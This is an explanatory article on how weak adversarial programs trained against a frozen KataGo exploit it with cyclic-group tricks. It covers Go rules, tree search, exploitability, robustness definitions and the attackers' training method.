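# Exploitable Superhuman Go Programs: What They Show About Capability and Robustness

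## What is a superhuman Go program, and why was one expected to be hard to exploit?

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022 researchers began training much weaker programs against it, and one of these went on to win more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into blunders that an amateur would avoid. Human players then learned the method and used it to beat KataGo.

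AI systems had improved quickly on ordinary inputs (average-case performance), but it was unclear whether those gains carried over to inputs chosen to make the systems fail (worst-case performance). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) presented its result as evidence on this question. The researchers picked KataGo because they thought the way Go works and the way programs learn it would make KataGo an unusually hard target.

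### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones from the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on their next turn unless its owner saves it first.

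An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stone without a liberty, unless the move captures something. The opponent can therefore capture a group with one eye by filling every liberty outside it and then playing inside the eye. A group with two eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group is dead if its owner cannot prevent its capture, even while its stones are still on the board. Players often leave dead stones there because capturing them would waste moves. When two groups without two eyes surround each other, the players race to fill liberties, and a player who miscounts by one liberty can lose dozens of stones.

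In a ko, two players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the ko rule requires a player to move elsewhere before retaking. The broader superko rule bars any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the scoring that most programs use, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White also gets a few points for moving second, usually with an extra half point to prevent draws. At the end, human players agree on which groups are dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues ran their games under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, which omit this step, so every stone still on the board counts as alive.

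When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board before White's first move.

### How the programs choose a move

Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many for any program to calculate the game to the end. Nearly all strong programs now follow the design of AlphaZero, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Its main component is a neural network that takes in a board position and gives two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning.

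A program can play straight from the policy head, which researchers call playing without search, but it normally adds a Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass of the search starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The program runs the network on that position, adds it to the tree, and uses the value estimate to update every position along the path. Each pass is called a visit, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of search effort.

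On the way down, AlphaZero's search picks at each step the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far after move a, P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number of those visits that went to the move, and c is a constant. The first term directs visits towards moves that have turned out well so far, and the second towards moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the budget runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

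The search therefore gives few or no visits to a move that the policy head rates as very improbable, unless the search budget is very large. It also uses the same network on the opponent's turns, so it predicts an opponent that plays like the program.

The network learns by self-play, from games that the program plays against itself. It starts from random settings and uses no human games. After each game, training adjusts the policy head to imitate the moves that the search chose, and the value head to predict who won. Because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy head alone, this training makes the network stronger, which in turn improves the next round of search.

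### What KataGo adds

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It uses the AlphaZero loop but runs it with much less computation. The network has several extra heads, which predict things such as the opponent's next move and which player will own each point at the end. KataGo does not use these predictions when it plays. Their purpose is to give the network more to learn from in every game, including games it loses.

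KataGo also adds global pooling, which feeds board-wide summaries back into the network, because layers that cover only small neighbourhoods are slow to pass information across the board. During self-play, it uses quick searches for most moves and full searches for some, so that it can play more games. The network also receives a few hand-made features. One marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a series of ataris that can cross the whole board and that neural networks handle badly. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's modifications protect it from some known weaknesses of earlier Go networks.

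KataGo overtook two earlier open programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after only 513 V100 GPU-days of training. One V100 GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. By the time of the attack, KataGo's strongest network had trained for more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days. This 2022 network was the first that the researchers attacked.

### How strong the programs are

Before neural networks, the best programs needed a large head start against top players. Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten professionals of the highest rank, 9 dan, only with handicaps of four or five stones (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). DeepMind's AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in Seoul. Lee's one win came after three straight losses (Fortune, 2016). An updated version then won all 60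 of its unofficial online games against leading players, including the Chinese champion Ke Jie (Fortune, 2017).

The evidence that KataGo is superhuman is less direct. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo, early in its own training, beat ELF OpenGo. The rest of the evidence consists of estimates. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network is well above the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, and far beyond them at ten million. They are inconsistent about the same network without search, calling it competitive with top professionals in one passage and comparable to a top-100 European player in another. Most of Europe's top hundred are amateurs, so these levels are far apart. The difference hardly matters with a few thousand visits per move, because at either level that much search would make the program too strong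 for any human to expect to beat by ordinary play.

For years, professionals regularly played strong programs, but only casually. According to Frank Lantz's newsletter, the Chinese program FineArt gives a two-stone handicap to any professional who challenges it online and wins about 90% of the games, with each player allowed a minute per move. No such series carried real prize money until the summer of 2026.

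### The match in Seoul, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who tops the world rankings, played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026 and won the series 2–1. He received a two-stone handicap in every game, as well as extra thinking time. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course from the Go-teaching site Go Magic, explains that these advantages were meant to even up the match, since humans can no longer compete with the top programs on level terms.

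The conditions favoured Shin in other ways. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and had 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). The organisers also stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns, the newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported. Shin therefore faced KataGo at a practical setting, well short of the most extreme one in the research, because ten million visits in 20 seconds would mean half a million a second, far more than four such cards can manage.

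Reports put the two-stone head start at 17 to 18.5 points, and Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start of each game. In the first game, an unexpected opening from KataGo unsettled Shin. Shin's estimated chance of winning began to fall after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102. Shin resigned at move 245.

In the second game, Shin planned to reduce the open area of the board. He steered the opening into a very long standard sequence in one corner, which ran to move 53 and used up nearly a quarter of the board while his lead stayed intact. At move 160 he cut off a large white group in the centre, which gained points but complicated the position, and his estimated chance of winning dropped as low as 89% before he found a way through. He won by four and a half points after almost five hours. The third game had no big fight in the centre. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026)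 describes this as matching the approach Shin had announced beforehand, which was to avoid battles and hold secure territory. He won by eleven and a half points.

The first game shows that figures like 99% can mislead. An engine's estimate assumes that engines play both sides from that position, so it doesn't measure a human's chances. Professionals who start with a two-stone handicap and an estimated 99% chance of winning still lose most of their games to FineArt.

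Nobody reported that Shin used an exploit, and his play looks nothing like one. He protected a lead with sound moves and gave KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. *PC Gamer*, in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, wrongly called him the first human to defeat KataGo. People using the exploit had done that years before, without a handicap. Shin was the first to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

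Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best human, with hours to think and a careful plan, is around two stones weaker than KataGo on 20 seconds a move. That is closer than many in the Go world had assumed. 观察者网 relayed the view from Korea that a single win would have counted as a success, and that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. The gap is still wide, since top players beat each other by a few points, and KataGo gave away about 18 and won one of the three games. KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary play, which is the sense that matters for the exploit.

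### Why a superhuman program looked hard to exploit

Game theory has an exact measure of a player's worst-case weakness. The exploitability of a strategy π is

E(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the average result that an opponent σ gets against π, and v is the result that perfect play guarantees. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, let the players alternate colours, and v is zero. A perfect player then has exploitability 0, and a player that some opponent always beats has exploitability 1. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo proves a value of at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94.

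Nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable a Go program is, because that depends on the best result any possible opponent could get against it. Researchers can only build the strongest attacker they can and treat its result as a lower bound. Until someone built a good attacker, people could only argue that KataGo was robust.

One argument was that self-play should have removed the easy weaknesses from a Go program, whereas ordinary training leaves them in image classifiers. Classifiers can match humans at naming what is in a photograph, but an attacker can make them fail with changes a person would barely notice. Ordinary training never exposes a classifier to an opponent. Developers can also train it on attacks, which is called adversarial training, but this helps only somewhat and takes a lot of computation. Self-play seemed to include adversarial training automatically, since in every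 game the program faces an opponent trying to beat it. If KataGo had an obvious weakness, one copy should have found it and won with it, and training on those games should have corrected it. Wang and colleagues accepted that KataGo must have some weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach in a game this large, but they expected the easy ones to be gone.

A theorem also supported the hope that self-play would produce programs that are hard to exploit. In an idealised form of self-play that George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly plays the best response to the opponent's average play so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, and a player at equilibrium has exploitability zero. In rock-paper-scissors, both averages converge to playing each choice a third of the time.

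The theorem applies only if the learner finds exact best responses and remembers all past play. KataGo's training meets neither condition, because it improves the current network in small steps, using recent games, and visits only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Self-play can fail without these conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that trains only to beat its latest self cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without becoming harder to beat.

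Whether this matters for Go depends on how much Go resembles rock-paper-scissors. In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued that real-world games become more transitive as skill rises: among strong players, if A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C. They compared such games to a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the variety of playing styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards its upper tip, where KataGo would sit. On this view, self-play might cycle between styles early in training but should stop doing so as the program improves, and a program that regularly beat KataGo would simply be a better Go player.

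Search seemed to add further protection. Even if the network misjudged a position, a search of thousands of visits would let KataGo look ahead, find the bad outcome and choose another move. Wang and colleagues likened search to the simulation and self-reflection that other researchers were adding to language models to make them more reliable.

These arguments are reasonable, but they don't cover an opponent built to beat one particular program. Such an opponent need not be good at Go at all, whereas self-play prepares a program for opponents that resemble it, and the spinning top describes what happens as players get better at the game as a whole.

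## How can a player that loses to amateurs beat a program that beats professionals?

The program that won 97% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network lost to Tony Wang, a novice at Go and the first author of the paper that presented it. Researchers call such a program an adversary because they trained it only to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. This one is called the original cyclic adversary, after the closed rings of stones that it gets KataGo to build. The adversary loses to novices but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so playing strength can't be a single quantity.

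### Average strength and worst-case loss

Suppose we know a player's average result against every possible opponent, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The player's average strength is the mean of those results, weighted by how common each opponent is. Its exploitability depends only on the worst result, even if the opponent who achieves it is rare.

A player's average score is a poor guide to its worst-case score, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose one player always picks rock, a second picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, and a third picks evenly at random. Against opponents split evenly between the three choices, all three players average 0. But their exploitabilities are 1, 0.25 and 0, because an opponent who always plays paper beats the first every time, gains a quarter of a point per game from the second and gains nothing from the third. If nine in ten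 opponents play scissors and the rest play paper, the player who always picks rock averages 0.8, which looks like excellent play, but its exploitability is still 1.

Strong opponents don't necessarily expose a weakness either. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) matched a nearly perfect player of Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker used in research, against a highly exploitable one. The near-perfect player won only 30% of the maximum possible winnings because it played to avoid losing and didn't search for its opponent's mistakes. Similarly, KataGo could play professionals and other engines for years without anyone noticing a weakness.

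Self-play has a similar weakness, because it corrects a mistake only to the extent that the mistake loses games between copies of the program. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that large rings of stones that are not already safe come up in probably less than one ordinary game in a thousand. Even if KataGo lost every such game that it should have won, its win rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, less than one point on the rating scale that Go players use. Fixing the mistake would therefore barely improve KataGo's results in self-play, even though an opponent who can create such a position in nearly every game wins nearly every game.

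### Players who beat each other in a circle

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as non-transitive if, for at least one trio of players, A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Rock, paper and scissors are the standard example of such a trio, and the adversary, KataGo and a novice are another.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a version of the program that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

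In rock-paper-scissors, the rules create the circle, because every fixed choice loses to some other choice. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so there is a perfect strategy that would at least break even against anyone. Circles in Go can therefore only come from players' mistakes. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists Go among the games where self-play provably converges to unexploitable play, and places the danger in games with hidden information, such as poker. That proof covers only idealised self-play, not KataGo's training.

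The circle also spans a wider range of skill than the ones in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), which form between players of roughly equal skill. Its players range from beginner level to far above the best human.

### Why no rating fits all three players

Go ratings commonly use the Elo system, which gives each player one number. If A's rating is D points higher than B's, A should win a share of games equal to

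p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Turning this round gives the lead that a win rate implies:

D = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits per move. That makes p / (1 − p) about 36 and the rating gap D about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network's rating was about 4,500 even with 512 visits, when the top human's was 3,845. If ratings worked for this matchup, the adversary would be rated above 5,100, well over a thousand points higher than the top human.

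Tony Wang played one of the team's attackers twice and won by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 points as Black, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He also played the team's other attacker, which tricks KataGo into ending the game too early, and won by more than 250 points with each colour.

Two games are a small sample, but the team also ran the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games and ranked at around 17 kyu, which is novice level (lower kyu numbers mean stronger players). GNU Go, an older program without a neural network, ranks at 10 to 11 kyu on the same server, and Lee Sedol is about 2,070 Elo points stronger than GNU Go by the paper's estimates. The adversary is therefore more than 2,000 points weaker than a top professional when rated on its games against people, but more than 1,000 points stronger when rated on its games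 against KataGo.

Better measurement would not close this gap. Write R_A, R_K and R_N for the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and the novice. Whatever the three numbers are,

(R_A − R_K) + (R_K − R_N) + (R_N − R_A) = 0

A single strength rating for each player cannot explain these results. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so the winner's rating minus the loser's would have to be positive in all three matchups. But those three differences add up to zero, because each player's rating is added once and subtracted once.

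The adversary chooses its moves by predicting its opponent's replies, and in the games against people it still predicted those of KataGo playing without search, which a human had no particular reason to play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model would have helped much, since their adversaries often do badly even against other versions of KataGo. That is a guess, because they had no accurate model of a human opponent to test it with. The games therefore leave open whether the adversary has some general skill that they failed to bring out. The circle still holds, because the same program, still predicting KataGo's replies, beats KataGo and loses to a novice.

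### Attacks before KataGo

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) had reported a similar reversal in simulated robots. The researchers attacked control programs that another team had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. The adversarial blocker never stands up but collapses into contorted positions on the ground, and the runner loses 86% of the time, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. Training the adversary took less than 3% as many steps as training the program it beat.

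To find out why this worked, the researchers fixed the runner's information about its opponent at a typical starting position, so it could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time. So whether the blinded or the sighted runner is better depends on the opponent, and the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw of its body. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

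These robots performed below human level and did no search, so a sceptic could reasonably say that the victims were not very good yet and that more capable ones would stop losing this way. In a physical simulation, a small change to the victim's movements can also make it lose, whereas a Go program has to choose a clearly bad move.

Timbers and colleagues pointed out that if one player never changes, the game becomes an ordinary learning problem for the other, so a program can learn an approximate best response. They tested this method on games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and it recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of the true value. They then trained their own copy of AlphaZero to play Go. Without any search, this copy won every game against two older Go programs, GNU Go and the stronger Pachi. The method learned to beat the copy at every search budget they tried, though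 it took longer when the copy searched more.

The attacker won because the computer scoring rules counted dead stones that human players would have removed at the end of the game. Under human scoring, AlphaZero would have won. In chess, the method beat an early version of the team's AlphaZero but failed against versions with more training. The team attributed this to the attacker never winning a game it could learn from. A later edition of the paper reported win rates of 90% against an AlphaZero copy without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. Nobody outside DeepMind could test that copy, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate that its strength with 800 visits was somewhere between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman. The work left open whether the method would beat a program that was clearly stronger than any person.

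Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took their idea from attacks on image classifiers. They added one or two stones to a position from a real game, in places where the stones should make no difference, and used a strong engine to confirm that each stone was worth no more than a pass. They looked for positions where the extra stones made a program choose an obviously losing move. With two added stones and 50 visits per move, KataGo made such a mistake in at least one position in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they used. Amateur players agreed that the move was plainly inferior in 90% of the examples they checked.

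In one example, KataGo could have killed a large white group but instead saved four stones of its own. The network gave the winning move such a low probability that a 50-visit search did not reveal how good it was.

This shows that KataGo has bad blind spots close to normal positions, but an opponent in a real game can't use the method. When two stones are added, one of them is KataGo's, so the attacker would have to choose a move for KataGo. Wang and colleagues objected that anyone with that power could simply make KataGo resign. The search was also very short. Lan and colleagues objected to the first attack by Wang's team, which won by getting KataGo to pass while dead stones still counted as alive. They considered this a win by scoring rule, much like the one Timbers and colleagues had found. That objection doesn't apply to the original cyclic adversary, which captures the stones on the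 board.

### Three ways to be robust

Exploitability is a crude measure for programs like these because, as Timbers and colleagues noted, a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggested looking at how hard the weakness is to find. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by a team that shares members with Wang's, uses that idea as one of its three definitions of robustness.

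A program has **human robustness** if it avoids mistakes that people would not make. In a hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer can stop the game at any point and let a person of ordinary skill choose some of the program's moves. If that person could consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win, the program is not human-robust. Because the observer picks the moment, the person does not need to know in advance where the trap is. The win must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. Some beginners, for example, rush to capture stones that are already dead, which usually wastes moves but could happen to stop an attack.

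KataGo fails this test easily. In the cyclic attacks, KataGo's ring surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones that has few liberties and cannot defend itself. An amateur who took over in time would capture that group and save the ring.

**Training-compute robustness** is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program in at least a fraction 1 − p of games while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can search every possible training method, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit. For p = 50%, the computation used to train the program itself is always an upper limit, since a second program of equal strength would win half the games. An attacker who can copy the program's weights needs no training to reach 50%.

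The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network took 21,681, more than the minimum Wang and colleagues calculated. At p = 3%, the network's robustness is therefore at most about a tenth of the compute used to train it.

**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve when it gets more computation during the game. The natural comparison is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. For an early KataGo network, Wang and colleagues estimate that fifty times as many visits adds about 830 Elo points, enough to win 99% of games against that copy. The 2022 network still lost 72% of its games against the original cyclic adversary after its visits increased from 4,096 to ten million, a factor of more than 2,000.

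A program can do well by one definition of robustness and badly by the others. Some later versions of KataGo recovered quickly against particular attackers when given more search, even though those attackers took little compute to train and an amateur could have avoided their traps. For someone relying on a program, human robustness seems the most useful of the three definitions, because it concerns failures that nobody would expect from a program with its record.

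### Is KataGo still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* appeared in early 2023, after a strong amateur had used the cyclic attack by hand to beat top programs. It argued that if people can beat the strongest programs, those programs are not superhuman.

One commenter replied that the credit belonged to a computer, since a program had found the method using up to 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The post's author compared this to ordinary preparation, arguing that a chess player who beats Magnus Carlsen with a line found at home with an engine, or heard from a friend, has still beaten him. The commenter partly agreed, but thought it was borderline when the preparation meant querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

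A player who has learned the attack can beat KataGo without a computer at the board, and the win counts no matter who discovered the idea. But it doesn't show that people are better at Go than KataGo. Without that method, even the world's top player needs a two-stone head start to have a good chance of winning.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop version of the work by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, called KataGo only "near-superhuman" at the search settings they had beaten. They put "superhuman" in the title of the 2023 paper, once they could beat KataGo when it used much more search. Both versions use the word for average strength. After the follow-up research, Adam Gleave told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the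 worst cases.

Wu's wording is the most accurate, but it leaves out how uneven the comparison is. Nobody has trained a program against a frozen copy of a professional for thousands of GPU-days, so nobody knows how exploitable a top human would be under the same attack. Humans also change their play after losing in a strange way, while the victim in these experiments stays fixed. The test for human robustness avoids this problem by comparing the program's worst play with what an ordinary person would do in the same position. KataGo can be far stronger than any professional over a normal series of games and still lose a position that an amateur would have saved.

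## How were the attacking programs trained?

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with a modified version of KataGo's training process. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained the pass adversary, which wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. They then patched KataGo against that trick and trained the original cyclic adversary from scratch.

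### What the attacker could do

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and see. Wang and colleagues took most of theirs from Gleave and colleagues, who had attacked the simulated robots. The attacker controls one player in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Like any other player, it can only place stones or pass.

Go is zero-sum, so an adversary can make KataGo lose only by winning. In games that aren't zero-sum, an adversary can make the victim do badly without finding any weakness in it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes adversaries trained in a coin-collecting game. Every victim scored zero because the adversary ruined the game for both players by collecting no coins.

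The victim never learns during the attack. Gleave and colleagues defended this assumption by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training doesn't introduce new faults. Freezing the victim also gives the adversary an ordinary learning problem, because the position it faces after each move depends on KataGo's reply, and the probability of each reply in a given position stays the same for a whole training stage.

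The attacker also has gray-box access, meaning it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs but can't see the weights. This rules out the usual attack on image classifiers, which uses the weights to calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. The attacker in Gleave and colleagues' earlier work saw only the victim's actions.

Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has roughly this kind of access. The researchers had more help than that, because KataGo's developers publish its code and saved copies of its network from throughout its training, and the attack used both. Someone attacking a closed program over the internet would have neither.

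### Learning from games against a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. It repeats four steps:

1. The adversary plays a batch of games against the victim. It searches 600 visits for each of its moves, while the victim uses whatever search budget the current stage of training sets.
2. The training program saves every position in which it was the adversary's turn, along with the share of visits that each move received and the final result.
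3. Training adjusts the adversary's policy head to match those shares and its value head to predict the result. The victim's network stays as it is.
4. The updated adversary plays the next batch. Once it wins often enough, a stronger victim takes over.

The training program leaves out the victim's turns because learning from them would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it. This means there is less to learn from each game. Tseng and colleagues note that a self-play game gives about twice as many examples of move choices, because both sides' moves count.

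The adversary's network is also much smaller than its victim's. It has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, compared with 40 blocks of 256 channels in the 2022 KataGo network, and it needs about 1/48 as much arithmetic to evaluate a position. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with about a third of its games on the full-size board.

### Searching with the victim's network

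An ordinary tree search uses the program's own network to choose moves for both sides. This works in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the program. An adversary that searched this way would prepare for an opponent that plays like itself, but KataGo plays differently.

Wang and colleagues introduced Adversarial MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search). On the adversary's turns, the search selects moves with AlphaZero's PUCT rule, which adds a move's average value to a bonus that grows with its policy probability and shrinks as its visits increase. On the victim's turns, the search samples a reply from the probabilities given by the policy head of the victim's network.

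An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the adversary is choosing between three moves after nine visits. Move B threatens a large group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo has one reply that saves the group. The constant c in the rule is 1.1, the value David Wu used in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo.

| Move | Q | P | Visits n | 1.1 · P · √9 / (1 + n) | Total |
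|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Move B has the highest total, so the search follows it, and it is now KataGo's turn. KataGo's policy head assigns a probability of 10% to the saving reply and 45% to each of two large moves elsewhere on the board. The tree already contains the positions after the saving reply and after one of the large moves, where the adversary's estimated chances of winning are 0.05 and 0.85 respectively. These average to the 0.45 in the table.

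This time the search draws the other move elsewhere. It adds the new position to the tree, runs the adversary's own network on it and gets 0.85 again. B now has three visits, and its average rises to (0.05 + 0.85 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.58. Over many visits the average approaches 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77, so the search comes to rate B highly.

An ordinary search would reject B because, on the opponent's turns, it applies the same formula from the opponent's side. Most visits would then go to the saving reply, and B's average would fall towards 0.05. Rejecting B is right against an opponent who answers the threat, but KataGo usually doesn't answer it in this example, so B is the better move against KataGo. Only a search that uses KataGo's network can reveal this.

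Adversarial MCTS also changes its visit counts and averages to include only positions where it is the adversary's turn or the game is over. This fits the training method, which never trains the adversary's network on positions where the victim is about to move.

Timbers and colleagues had independently developed much the same search to attack DeepMind's copy of AlphaZero. Their search also drew the opponent's replies from the opponent's policy head.

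### How accurately the search predicts the victim

An adversary that samples replies from KataGo's policy head predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, it sometimes finds a better reply than its policy head suggests, so the adversary underestimates KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared three variants of Adversarial MCTS that differ in how closely they imitate the victim.

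| Variant | How it predicts a reply | Runs of the victim's network per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S ("sample") | Draws from the policy head | 1 |
| S++ | Averages the policy head over rotated and mirrored boards, as KataGo does when it chooses a move without search | Up to 8 |
| R ("recursive") | Runs a whole search for the victim | As many as the victim's visits |

The recursive variant models the victim perfectly, apart from the randomness in KataGo's search, if it uses the victim's own settings. But it can multiply the adversary's visits by the victim's, so an adversary that searches 600 visits and simulates 4,096 victim visits at each step would need up to about 2.5 million visits for a single move.

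Predicting the victim's moves more accurately helped the pass adversary a lot. Against the 2022 KataGo network with 8 visits per move, it won 15% of its games with the S variant and 87.8% with the recursive variant, which models the victim perfectly. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also reports the 87.8% figure. With 16 victim visits, even the recursive variant won only 8%, so prediction error explains only part of the pass adversary's difficulty against victims that search.

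The original cyclic adversary depends less on accurate prediction. S++ did no better than S, and R did no better than S against victims with up to 128 visits, because S was already winning nearly every game. Testing R against much larger search budgets would have taken too much compute.

A recursive search that simulates only a few victim visits may still help. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, looked at nine games that the cyclic adversary had lost to KataGo with a million visits per move. In five of them, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let KataGo escape. Simulating 10 victim visits found the right move in two of those five positions, 100 visits found it in three, and 100,000 found it in all five. The sample is small, and Pelrine picked these positions because the adversary had gone wrong there, but they suggest that the adversary lost some games because its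 search modeled KataGo as overlooking a threat that KataGo's search had found.

Wang and colleagues used the S variant for training and for most of their tests. They also proposed training a separate network to predict the moves KataGo chooses after searching, which would take almost as little computation as S. But this network would start from a copy of KataGo's weights, which their threat model doesn't allow. Starting from random weights would avoid the problem but would probably take a very large number of games.

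### From random moves to a full-strength victim

Both adversaries started with random weights. The threat model ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and the researchers also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to explore unusual play. An adversary that started as a copy of KataGo might only have become a slightly stronger version of it.

A random network loses almost every game against a strong program. If every game ends in a loss, the value head learns to predict a loss everywhere, so its predictions don't help the search choose between moves. Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem in chess. KataGo's extra heads reduce it because they let the network learn which stones tend to survive, even from games it loses.

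The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of gradually stronger victims. They varied the victim's strength by using checkpoints (copies of KataGo's network saved earlier in its training) and by changing how many visits the victim could use.

The pass adversary's curriculum had six stages, all against victims without search. The first victim was a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was the 2022 network. The adversary moved to the next stage whenever it won more than half its games. Without search, the first checkpoint lost every test game against a program that played random legal moves, which probably explains how an adversary that started as a random network could begin to win.

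The patch removed that easy starting point by preventing KataGo from passing until the only moves left are inside territory that the opponent could never take. With the patch, the quarter-trained checkpoint no longer lost to random moves, and the pass adversary lost every game against the 2022 network.

The curriculum for the original cyclic adversary therefore started much further back, with a tiny network from less than 1% of the way through KataGo's training. It ran for 28 stages. The first 11 led up to the patched 2022 network without search, and the rest roughly doubled that network's search budget each time, from 2 visits to 131,072. The adversary needed to win more than half its games to advance, and more than three quarters once the 2022 network was using search.

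The curriculum gave the adversary wins to learn from at each stage, but it had to find new ways of winning as it moved to later checkpoints. What worked against the earliest checkpoint did little against later ones, and the finished attack works on the quarter-trained checkpoint and the 2022 network but not on the earliest checkpoint. Wang and colleagues concluded that different checkpoints have different weaknesses.

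### What the two attackers cost

The pass adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train, equivalent to about three weeks on one V100 chip. The original cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years. The team used several newer kinds of chip and converted the totals to V100 GPU-days by measuring how quickly each kind could generate games.

Most of the compute used to train the cyclic adversary went into games against victims that search. According to Tseng and colleagues, the first version that could beat the 2022 network without search took only 164 GPU-days to train. After about 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 65% of its games against the patched network with 4,096 visits, and after about 1,200 it won 94%. The finished version won 95.7%.

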